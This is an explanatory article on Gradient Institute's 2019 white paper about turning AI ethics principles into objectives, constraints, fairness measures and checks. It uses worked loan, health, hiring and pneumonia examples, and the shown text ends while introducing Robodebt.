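# "Practical Challenges for Ethical AI": Gradient Institute's 2019 White Paper

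## The paper, its authors and its central claim

*Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* is a white paper on why ethical principles are hard to build into machine learning systems, which derive their decision rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit research organisation, published it on 3 December 2019. The paper is 24 pages long and contains no equations. Its central claim is that designers have to put ethics into mathematical form before a machine can act on it.

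The Australian Government had published eight principles, *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), less than a month earlier, on 7 November. Under the principles, which the news site InnovationAus listed at the launch, AI should serve the well-being of people, society and the environment, respect human-centred values and be fair. It should also protect privacy and be secure, reliable, safe, transparent and explainable. People should be able to challenge it ("contestability"), and someone should be accountable for it. Adoption was voluntary. Telstra, Microsoft and two banks were to try the principles out, but Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, dismissed the launch as a public relations exercise that would not change what companies do. The white paper does not mention the national principles, but it deals with the step that comes after them, such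 as deciding what a bank's loan software should calculate once the bank has signed up to "fairness".

### The institute and the authors

IAG, Australia's largest general insurer, founded Gradient Institute with the University of Sydney and Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. They announced it on 13 December 2018. According to the University of Sydney's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018), IAG was the lead partner and hoped to be an early user of the institute's tools. All three founders funded the institute, according to MINT Research, a group at the Australian National University. Insurers set premiums by predicted risk, so the lead partner had a direct stake in how the law treats automated decisions. That stake is relevant to the paper's discussion of regulation, though none of the paper's worked examples is about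 insurance pricing.

Eight people wrote the paper, and seven of them came from machine learning or engineering. Tiberio Caetano, the chief scientist, had a background in physics and had co-founded Ambiata, which IAG bought in 2014. Bill Simpson-Young, the chief executive, had run a team of 100 engineers, data scientists and designers at Data61. Lachlan McCalman, the chief practitioner, had led a machine learning group there, and Dan Steinberg had been a research engineer at Data61 too. Simon O'Callaghan had applied machine learning to robotics and geophysics, and Alistair Reid had applied it to images from unmanned aircraft. Finn Lattimore worked on causal inference, the study of how to work out an action's effects, and the institute announced her *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019) ten days after the white paper. The eighth, Linda Przhedetsky, specialises in policy and consumer protection.

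The authors also thank 20 people who commented on drafts. They include the legal scholars Will Bateman, Lyria Bennett Moses and Kimberlee Weatherall, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the actuary Chris Dolman, and Simon Longstaff, who heads The Ethics Centre in Sydney. Some had ties to the institute. Duncan Ivison had spoken for the University of Sydney at its founding, and Weatherall, Lazar and Dolman were fellows by August 2020. The group's range of expertise probably helped the chapters on law and oversight, but comments from colleagues are less rigorous than a journal's anonymous review.

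### Data, an objective and constraints

Gradient Institute describes an AI system as working from three inputs: data, objectives and constraints. An objective is a quantity that the system must make as large or as small as possible, such as profit. A constraint is a limit that it must respect while pursuing the objective. The system's decisions depend only on these inputs. The paper's central claim is that software lacks the unwritten knowledge a loan officer has about what would be indecent or absurd. Any moral consideration meant to affect the system's decisions must therefore be included in its objectives, data or constraints.

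The paper's main example is a bank that wants to approve the loan applications that will earn it the most in the long run. The bank holds card transactions and credit histories. Its designers first train a model on the records of past customers, including both those who repaid and those who did not, to identify which transaction patterns are associated with repayment. The bank then uses the model to estimate each new applicant's probability of repayment, and the system uses these probabilities to approve or refuse applications in whatever way brings the most profit.

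The authors give no figures, but simple ones show the mechanism. Say the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $4,000 on one that the customer does not. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the expected profit on a loan is

1,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*) = 5,000*p* − 4,000,

which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.8. An applicant at 0.85 is worth $250 to the bank and gets the loan. An applicant at 0.75 would cost it $250 and does not. Nobody at the bank wrote a rule that refuses people below 80%. The rule fell out of the objective and two amounts of money, and this is the difference from ordinary software that the authors stress: the programmer specifies a goal and finds out afterwards what conduct the goal produces.

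Suppose the model puts every applicant from some racial minority at 0.78, perhaps because the bank has few records of such customers. The system refuses all of them. The calculation has no term for race or discrimination, so the refusals count only as avoided losses. The authors make the same point without numbers, saying that the system would turn away a whole minority if that maximised profit, with no understanding that this was discriminatory. They add that harms of this kind rarely come from malice.

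A constraint is one way to rule it out. The paper gives no worked example, but the institute had given one earlier that year in a submission to the Australian government. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019), in *Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation*, point out that a computer cannot follow the instruction "be fair", but can follow an instruction to set prices that maximise total profit while the profit margins on men and on women differ by no more than 10%. In symbols, with *m* for the margin on each group, the constraint is |*m*(men) − *m*(women)| ≤ 10%.

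Take a firm with three possible price lists:

| Price list | Profit | Margin on men | Margin on women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.0m | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| B | $9.4m | 26% | 17% | 9 points |
| C | $8.9m | 21% | 20% | 1 point |

The system picks A without the constraint and B with it, and the firm can see that this improvement in fairness costs it $600,000. The system does not pick C, because B's gap of 9 points already satisfies the limit and there is no extra reward for a smaller one. The rule also covers only the groups it names, so a price list that concentrated the margins on pensioners or migrants would pass as long as the results for men and women were about equal.

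The rule is also ambiguous, which the submission does not discuss. "Differ by no more than 10%" could mean ten percentage points, as above, or that one margin may exceed the other by at most a tenth. On the second reading, B fails because 26 is about 50% more than 17, and the system has to choose C. Caetano and Simpson-Young offer the rule as an example of mathematical precision, but they don't specify which reading they intend, and half a million dollars depends on it. If anything, this supports their case that translating ethics into instructions is hard.

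The central claim is close to a description of how systems like the bank's work, but the word "ignore" needs some care. A consideration that nobody specified can still shape the decisions through the data. If past loan officers were prejudiced, their decisions are in the records, and a model that learns from those decisions will tend to repeat them. Nothing in the system counteracts this pattern. It is much less clear whether the claim also fits language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and take instructions in ordinary language.

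"Practical Challenges for Ethical AI" derives four tasks from this claim, in the order a team would meet them. The team must first state its aim as precise, measurable quantities. It must then build a system that delivers that aim, taking care with biased data, cause and effect, and uncertainty. Because the stated aim will never quite match the real one, people must be able to inspect, understand and correct the system. Finally, someone must answer for the system's decisions, and the paper discusses regulation as part of this task. Each task assumes some success with the one before, so good data and careful testing are of little help to a bank that chose the wrong objective.

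### Where the ideas came from

Most of this had been published before the paper. In *Ethics by numbers*, McCalman (2018) wrote that a machine learning system must be given its ethics as an explicit mathematical formula. The article first ran in The Conversation by October 2017, while he worked at Data61. His example is a university that selects students by predicting their marks with an algorithm optimised for average accuracy. In a male-dominated course, he says, the algorithm might be right 90% of the time overall but only 50% of the time for women.

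If women are a tenth of the applicants, accuracy of 50% for them and about 94% for men gives 90% overall. Raising women's accuracy by ten points would add one point to the average, but so would raising men's by a little over one point. An objective based only on average accuracy therefore gives no preference to the larger improvement for women. McCalman's remedy was to change the objective to give equal weight to accuracy for men and for women.

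In *D61+ Live*, an interview from his time at Data61, McCalman separated the problem of deciding what a system should achieve and how to trade profit against fairness from the problem of writing a system that does it. He called the first an ethical question, not a technical one. These problems became the first two tasks of the white paper.

The institute's first blog post, "Helping machines to help us", appeared on 6 December 2018, a week before the founders' announcement. Data61 reprinted it in Gradient Institute's *A powerful genie* (2019). The post compares machine learning to a powerful genie that grants wishes exactly as stated. An algorithm takes into account "only the goal and the data provided"; the post does not yet list constraints as a separate input. In one example, a retail chain asks for the most profitable personalised discounts. The algorithm finds shoppers who respond well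 to offers on soft drinks and extends the offers to people who live nearby or share an ethnic surname. As a result, it sends deals on fresh produce to rich suburbs and deals on chips to poor ones. The post proposes better design and explicitly rejects handing the decisions back to people. The white paper softens this position by giving human oversight its own chapter.

If designers must write ethics into a system, someone has to choose which ethics. The institute encountered this question often enough that McCalman wrote a post about it in March 2019, *Whose ethics?*. The white paper cites the post where the authors urge designers to consult the full range of people a system may affect, because an objective that measures average performance can hide harm to minorities. This advice is sound, but it does not settle who decides when the people consulted disagree, and the authors leave that largely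 to whoever is responsible for the system.

The submission to government was the fullest earlier version of the white paper's argument. It responded to *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), the Data61 discussion paper of April 2019 that proposed a draft set of national principles. Caetano and Simpson-Young objected that the draft mixed values with the means of securing them. They wanted three basic values (wellbeing, fairness and autonomy), with legal compliance, transparency, contestability and accountability treated separately as requirements or useful properties. They also argued that the draft's requirement to do no harm made its requirement of net benefits redundant, because an action that matters ethically and harms nobody can only do good. Taken literally, the no-harm requirement would also block a system that improved thousands of lives but did trivial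 harm to one person.

Their sharpest criticism is of the draft's risk assessment. The discussion paper measured risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its cost. By that measure, a system that costs each of 1,000 people $1 is as risky as one that costs a single person $1,000 and the rest nothing, because the method records only the average, which is the same in both cases. This is the same point McCalman made about the university, applied to a government's toolkit.

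The final principles of November 2019 dropped the separate headings for net benefits, doing no harm and legal compliance, all of which the submission had criticised. They kept separate headings for transparency, contestability and accountability. The government had consulted the general public, so the changes cannot be credited to the institute alone.

Caetano and Simpson-Young also set out a seven-step design process: identify what matters, measure it, build a system that can influence it, estimate the effects of different settings, show the trade-offs to the people in charge, test, and repeat. The white paper's first three tasks largely overlap with these steps. The fourth developed from the submission's call for effective accountability, including a review of whether discrimination law is adequate for automated decisions.

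### After publication

Five months later Caetano presented the paper on an OECD blog. *Three habits to cultivate when converting ethical AI principles* (Caetano, 2020) describes the paper as an account of the high-priority challenges that the institute wanted to address, which makes it a work programme as well as an analysis. The post draws on a year of projects with companies and agencies. It recommends putting effort where it has most effect, making guidance only as specific as necessary, and giving people questions instead of to-do lists.

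One suggested question is how badly a system could behave while still meeting the goal its designers set. This turns the central claim into a test. In the examples above, the bank's system could refuse an entire minority, and the firm's could overcharge pensioners. The post also corrects an impression the white paper can leave, that making a system fairer between groups requires making it less accurate. Caetano had seen organisations narrow a gap by making their algorithm less accurate for the better-served group. They could instead collect better data on the worse-served group, which is harder but leaves nobody worse off.

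The paper seems to have attracted little public discussion. Web searches for its title turn up no outside reviews, though academic citation indexes may hold more. Apart from the institute's own pages and Caetano's post, the only mention they turn up is a listing among Przhedetsky's work in her biography on the website of the legal publisher LexisNexis.

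## Stating the aim in numbers: proxies and fairness measures

"Practical Challenges for Ethical AI" stresses that the first of its four tasks, stating the aim as measurable quantities, takes value judgements as well as mathematics. The team must choose something measurable, decide whether to give the system data on characteristics such as sex and race, choose a formula for fairness, and decide how much of one aim to give up for another.

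### Choosing something to measure

Designers cannot measure some of the things that matter most, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, police know how many people they arrest but not how many crimes take place, so a model meant to predict crime may predict arrests instead. The system then optimises for the proxy, and any difference between the proxy and the real aim affects its decisions.

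The paper's main evidence is a study, published less than six weeks earlier, of an American health algorithm. Hospitals and insurers use such software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their later medical records. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

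The "risk" in the score was a forecast of the patient's medical costs, and it was about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 at the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this gap to spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of poorer access to care and worse treatment by the health system. A score that forecast costs accurately therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

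How much a correction would raise the Black share of selected patients depends on the method. The researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no forecast can match. When the researchers trained new models, the top group was 14.1% Black under a model that predicted costs and 26.7% Black under one that predicted chronic conditions. The patients the second model picked accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, so a hospital that wanted only to find expensive patients would have done worse by switching.

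The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. Under the old version, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Under the new version, the difference was 7,758, which is 84% smaller.

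Gradient Institute reasonably warns that a better proxy might require more data and so intrude on patients' privacy. That concern did not apply here because the manufacturer kept the same inputs and changed only what the model predicted. The new target, a count of chronic conditions, is still a proxy. It counts mild and severe cases equally and misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are presumably more common among people who see doctors less.

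### Deleting the gender column

Leaving race out of the health algorithm did not protect Black patients. Many organisations still try to make a system fair by deleting protected attributes, the characteristics such as sex or race on which the law generally forbids unfair discrimination. The white paper gives the example of a résumé-screening system whose designers do this. Other entries in the résumés still reveal gender, so the system can go on discriminating, and it may even discriminate more. With gender deleted, a woman who spent five years raising children looks the same as a man who spent five years failing to find work, so if long unemployment counts against applicants, it counts against her too.

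Reid and O'Callaghan, who co-wrote the white paper, had built a small simulation of the problem for *Ignorance isn't bliss*. They generated artificial records of job applicants with two features, experience and gender. About 66% of the applicants were men, and suitable women tended to have less experience than suitable men. The model learned from past hiring decisions, which were a proxy for suitability.

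| | Model with gender | Model without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 74% |
| Women among those selected | 27% | 17% |

Women made up about 34% of the applicants, so they were under-represented in both models' selections, but much more so when the model was not given gender. The model with both features had learned to lower men's scores slightly, to offset the extra experience that men typically had. Suppose a woman with six years' experience is as suitable as a man with nine. A model given gender as well as experience can learn this, while a model given only experience ranks her with men who have six years.

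The accuracy figures mean little by themselves because only about 20% of the past applicants got the job, so a rule that rejected everyone would be right about 80% of the time. The change in women's share matters more, but it also results from how the authors built the data. "Practical Challenges for Ethical AI" acknowledges this, stating that deleting a protected attribute helps in some cases and harms in others, so a team has to test it.

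The evidence that real résumés reveal gender is much stronger. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started from 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms and matched men with women of similar skills and experience. They removed names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies. Given one man's résumé and one woman's, a language model could still tell which was which about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell close to 50% only when the researchers deleted the 40,000 most revealing features, and by then their screening model had become worse at predicting who would get a callback.

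A team that accepts all this may still not want to see people's gender or race. *Bias Is Not Color Blind* (Rabinovitch et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,621 hiring professionals and laypeople were asked to choose the best candidate using interview scores that favoured one gender or race. According to the Amsterdam School of Economics, the researchers told participants about the bias and how to correct it, but more than half still chose not to see the candidates' gender or race. When the time of day had skewed the scores instead, only 30% declined to see that information. Those who declined information worried more about their image, with some reason, since job seekers rated a manager who looked up gender as more biased.

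These choices were about individual candidates rather than software design, but a data science team that asks to keep the gender column probably meets the same suspicion. One compromise is to keep protected attributes for checking results but not use them to make decisions. That would have been enough to expose the health algorithm's bias. It would not let a model compensate as the one in the simulation did, but discrimination law may restrict that kind of compensation anyway.

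### Choosing a fairness measure

To check results by group, a team needs a fairness measure, a formula that compares how the system treats different groups. Researchers have proposed dozens. "Practical Challenges for Ethical AI" notes that some of them cannot be satisfied at the same time, and cites a proof without explaining it.

The proof came out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that developed the tool, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that one led to the other. Her argument rests on an identity:

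FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The terms are easier to follow in a loan system that flags likely defaulters and refuses them:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who really would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who really would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the system misses, so 1 − FNR is the share it catches.
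- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom it wrongly refuses.

The identity follows from counting. Among *N* applicants, *pN* would default, and the system flags (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the system refuses (1 − FNR)*pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV good payers. Dividing that by the total number of good payers, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

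In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because the tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

Suppose a bank has 200 younger and 200 older applicants. Half of the younger applicants and a fifth of the older ones would default. In each group, the system flags 80% of those who would default, and 80% of the applicants it flags would default. The first two rows of the table show the result, and the other two show ways to make the false positive rates equal.

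| | Good payers refused | Defaulters caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Older applicants | 8 of 160 (5%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Older, false positive rate raised to 20% | 32 of 160 (20%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 64 (50%) |
| Younger, false positive rate cut to 5% | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

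A younger applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as an older one. The bank can remove this difference by refusing 24 more older people who would have repaid, which helps nobody, or by refusing far fewer younger applicants, which lets 60 more defaulters through. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $4,000, this second option costs the bank $225,000 after counting the 15 extra good loans. A better predictor would shrink the problem because there would be fewer errors to distribute between the groups.

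*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three conditions for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. Scores should match outcome rates within each group, so that about 30% of the people who get a score of 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

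A few lines of algebra show why. Let *x* be the average score of people with the outcome and *y* the average score of people without it. A group's average score is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which must equal *p* under the condition on what scores mean. Rearranging gives *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, two different values of *p* can satisfy this equation only when *y* = 0 and *x* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires being close to one of the two special cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a loan officer or by software.

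The choice of measure therefore affects who bears the errors. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) suggests comparing how many people in need are missed in each group when a system hands out help, and how many people are wrongly penalised in each group when it hands out penalties. A loan refusal looks more like a penalty to the applicant, though a bank might well describe the loan as a benefit.

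### Setting the balance

The hardest example in "Practical Challenges for Ethical AI" is about child protection. An Indigenous community shows evidence of higher rates of serious abuse than a similar non-Indigenous community nearby, and the paper asks whether the authorities should remove fewer Indigenous children to keep removal rates equal. Doing so would leave some children in danger, but removing Indigenous children at a higher rate would further harm a people whose children Australian governments took away for much of the twentieth century, the Stolen Generations. The paper doesn't answer the question, and it is hard to see how a formula could.

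"Practical Challenges for Ethical AI" also claims, more generally, that many fairness measures require a system to make more errors overall to reduce differences between groups. In one sense this has to be right, because adding a constraint can only lower the best accuracy available on a given set of data or leave it unchanged. But the size of the loss is an empirical question, and in some settings it is close to zero.

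Rodolfa and colleagues measured how making a model fairer affected its accuracy in four settings. They ranked people for mental health outreach in a Kansas county, apartment buildings for safety inspections in San Jose, students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and classroom appeals on a crowdfunding site. Each programme could help only a fixed number, such as 500 people in Kansas. The unadjusted models were far better at finding cases of need in some groups than in others, by 50% in Kansas and by as much as 250% in El Salvador. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off score, so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group. The share of places that went to real cases of need changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

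Rodolfa and colleagues suggest this is because places were scarce. Near the cut-off of a short list, the people just above and just below are about equally likely to need help. Suppose 50 of 500 places move from people with a 58% chance of need to people with a 56% chance. The programme would then reach, on average, one fewer person in need, which lowers the share of places going to people in need by 0.2 percentage points. They expect larger losses where programmes select more people, or where need is much harder to predict from the data for one group.

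This is good evidence against assuming a large trade-off, but it does not carry over to the bank. A lender accepts or refuses every applicant instead of choosing a short list, and in the invented case equalising false positive rates raised errors among older applicants from 16 to 40. Separate cut-offs also require data on each applicant's group, which a team that has deleted the column no longer has. Other results are mixed. In Reid and O'Callaghan's simulation, the model that included gender was more accurate and better for women. Parasurama and Sedoc could remove a fair amount of gendered information from résumés before their screening model's performance began to fall. The white paper's claim that "many" measures demand a trade-off is defensible, but it does not indicate how small the trade-off can be.

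Where a real trade-off remains, someone has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another. The white paper predicted that this would need new ways to draw out people's preferences, and Gradient Institute later built one, the AI Impact Control Panel, with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation. It released the first version on 16 March 2022. The software is for managers who are not machine learning experts. According to its documentation, a technical team first supplies a set of candidate systems, with figures for how each performs on every measure. The manager rules out the unacceptable ones and then answers a series of questions, which the software adapts to earlier answers until it finds the preferred candidate. The software also records the questions and answers.

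In the earlier example of a firm with three price lists, a manager who will not accept a gap of more than 15 points between the margins on men and on women would rule out list A. The panel might then present lists B and C, and the manager would decide whether closing the gap from 9 points to 1 is worth giving up $500,000 in profit. If so, the firm uses C, which it would not have chosen under the fixed 10-point limit. Comparing options is a more natural way to find a balance than naming a number in advance. But the panel can offer only candidates that the technical team has built, on measures that the team has picked, and it records the preferences of the decision-makers, not those of the people who pay the prices. The code is also at an early stage of development, according to its documentation.

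The institute's work for Singapore's banks deals with the step before this, choosing the measures. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, had published principles under which a system must not systematically disadvantage any group without justification. It then set up a consortium called Veritas to make the principles usable. The institute wrote the fairness method with HSBC, the Singaporean bank UOB and others, including an arm of the institute's founder IAG. Corneille (2021), in *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative*, reported the method's completion in January 2021.

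Gradient Institute's *Fairness assessment framework for AI systems in finance* sets out 18 questions for the people responsible for a system. They have to list the harms and benefits it may cause and who receives them, derive fairness measures from that list, and commit to fairness objectives, preferably while still designing the system. An independent assessor then judges their evidence. Because a large bank may run hundreds of models, riskier systems get a fuller assessment. In one case study, on the marketing of personal loans, the team measured how far the marketing raised the default rate above that of customers who came to the bank unprompted, both overall and for groups at particular risk.

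Starting from harms is better than picking a formula from a list, because it makes a bank identify whom it might hurt before it decides what to measure. Its weakness is that the bank sets its own objectives. An assessor can establish that a system meets them, but modest objectives are easy to meet. Gradient Institute relies on banks publishing their assessments, so that customers, regulators and ethics panels can criticise the objectives. However, assessments were voluntary, and the institute could only hope that banks would publish them.

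### What a formula leaves out

Some critics think that writing fairness as a formula is itself a mistake. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five traps for technical work that treats a system in isolation from its social setting. Their "formalism trap" is the failure to capture the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which depends partly on procedure and context and remains open to dispute. Two banks could both have the figures in the loan table above, even if only one gives reasons for its decisions and hears appeals. They would score the same on every fairness measure discussed here. In the "portability trap", a team moves a solution to a setting where it no longer fits. A bank would do this if it copied the separate cut-offs from the Kansas outreach programme because they had proved fair there.

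Gradient Institute writes in the white paper that encoding an ethical aim accurately is "at times impossible", and that AI may be the wrong tool where no reasonable version exists. It gives the example of a pensioner who phones a call centre to ask for more time to pay a bill, after spending a large sum on a partner's sudden funeral. The rules forbid an extension. A human operator may grant one anyway, but a simple automated system would refuse, because the company never wrote down when its staff should make exceptions.

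The two sides disagree less about what formulas can capture than about what to do next. The institute's best argument is that a system without a fairness objective still has an objective, usually average accuracy or profit, and that this too distributes harm. That is a strong reason to write the aim down once an organisation has decided to automate, but it doesn't justify automating in the first place. The paper offers little guidance on that earlier decision, and no test for when an encoding is too poor to use. The call centre example shows why such a test is needed, since the company would learn what its rules had left out only when someone they failed to account for called.

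## Checking the system before it decides: data, causes and uncertainty

A system can have a well-chosen objective and still fail to meet it. Gradient Institute asks designers to check the data for past prejudice and for people it leaves out, to work out what the system's actions will cause, and to estimate how wrong its predictions could be. These checks are easier if people can see how the system works, but the white paper treats that transparency as a separate problem.

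### Biased data

In one of the white paper's examples, software that filters résumés for childcare jobs can pick up the prejudices of past managers, just as the bank's model could pick up those of past loan officers. If the managers preferred women to equally qualified men, the software learns to reject men. The records do not show whether a man who was turned down was suitable, so the team may need another source of information even to notice the bias.

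It also matters who appears in the data. Disadvantaged people are overrepresented in crime and welfare records and underrepresented in credit, purchase and education records. In another of the paper's examples, developers in a big city build an educational app using data from nearby, well-resourced schools, which can supply it most easily. The app then works better for children like those at these schools than for children in remote communities.

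A year later the institute tested such problems in a simulation, working with the Australian Human Rights Commission, two consumer organisations and Data61. *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented electricity retailer that offers its competitive contracts only to people it expects to be profitable. The researchers also invented the customers, which let them introduce separately the biases that often occur together in real data. They typically trained their model, a logistic regression, on 10,000 records. Logistic regression multiplies each item of data by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

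The table compares each group with everyone else. "All" is the gap in how often the company selected people for an offer, and "profitable" is the same gap among people recorded as profitable in the data.

| Source of the gap | Group | All | Profitable | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference in income | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | −25% | −4% | Lower the cut-off for the group | All −2%, profitable +5% |
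| Out-of-date records | Women | −16% | −13% | Retrain on current data | All −1%, profitable 0% |
| Prejudiced staff | South-east Asian Australians | −10% | −1% | Remove the bias from the records | All −1%, profitable 0% |
| Too few records | Under-25s | +23% | −9% | Add 900 records | Accuracy for the group up from 87% to 90% |
| No information about age | Under-25s | −18% | −9% | Let the model use age | All +5%, profitable +6% |

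Staff prejudice is the hardest case to detect. In this scenario, call centre workers are less willing to give customers with south-east Asian names or accents extra time to pay, so those customers build up late payments and look unprofitable. The gap among "profitable" customers is only 1%, because the company's biased records determine who counts as profitable. The 10% gap in offers is a warning sign, but a real difference in income could also produce a gap like that.

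The company therefore needs evidence from outside those records, such as a comparison of how its staff respond to different callers. Lattimore and colleagues mention a similar check on drug arrests. Police may search minorities more often, but drug traces in sewage show how much a whole community uses, regardless of whom the police search.

Deleting a protected attribute had opposite effects in two of the scenarios. Removing the sex column reduced the gap in offers to women from 16% to 10%. A gap remained because the model began to mark down people whose browsing history resembled women's. For young people, removing age and everything that revealed it created a gap, because their profitability depended on different factors from older people's and the model could no longer distinguish the two groups.

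Cleaning the data would not help in the income scenario, because the records were accurate. Lowering the cut-off almost equalised offers, but the selected Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander customers were then profitable 23% less often than others, compared with 8% less often before. The company would probably have to cancel some of their debts and bear the cost, and whether it should do so depends on its aims.

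The simulation is good evidence of how these biases work, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers knew which remedy to try because they had introduced the bias themselves. A real company that sees a gap has to find the cause, and it may have too little recent data to discard the old records.

### Cause and effect

Accurate data can still lead to dangerous advice when a system changes the conditions that produced them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care,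 where treatment brought their death rate below the average.

In an invented example, 5 in every 100 asthma patients die when they go to intensive care, but 25 would die if treated as outpatients. Among other patients, 11 in 100 die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients who receive the usual intensive care. But to decide whom to send home, the hospital needs to know their risk without it, which is 25%. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, 20 more of every 100 asthma patients will die. More records of the same kind won't solve this, because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

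Gradient Institute gets the causal lesson right but simplifies the history by saying that the designers inspected their model and noticed the asthma pattern. The project had trained several kinds of model, and the researchers found the pattern in one that expressed what it had learned as readable rules. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home.

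The project used logistic regression instead. That model also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could simply change the weight it gave to asthma. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on 9,847 of the patients, it also rated people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. The 1990s team had not recognised either problem. Caruana's team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

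The white paper's other modern example of mistaken causal reasoning is "ban the box" laws, which stop American employers from including a question about criminal records, often a tick box, on application forms. Supporters expected the laws to help black men, who are more likely to have a record. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested this by sending nearly 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after bans took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a typically black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction.

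The published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), gives slightly revised figures. Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one, so the box was a barrier for people with records. But at companies that had to remove it, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr compared these companies with employers that had never asked about records, to separate the ban's effect from other changes over the same period.

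They attribute this to employers using race to guess at criminal records they could no longer see. There was some evidence that black applicants without records lost callbacks and that white applicants with records gained them. The legislators made a similar mistake to a team that deletes a column of data and expects the system to stop using the information.

The white paper cites this experiment for the claim that the ban may have increased discrimination against young black and Hispanic men, but the researchers used only black and white names and measured callbacks, not jobs. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, studied employment and reported harm to minority men more broadly. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how that study had recorded the laws. After these corrections, one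 national survey still gave similar results, but another, with a much larger sample, no longer showed a clear effect on employment. The experiment's result on callbacks does not depend on either survey.

### Uncertainty

The pneumonia study also contains a simple check on uncertainty. Caruana and colleagues trained their model 100 times on different random samples of the patients and looked at how much its estimates varied. The model showed the risk of death falling after age 100. But the estimates varied widely at that age because very few patients were over 95, so the researchers concluded the fall was probably not real.

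The white paper's example of a system without such a check is Robodebt, the Australian Government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. When recipients did not supply their fortnightly earnings, the system divided their annual earnings evenly across the year and used the average to calculate what they owed.

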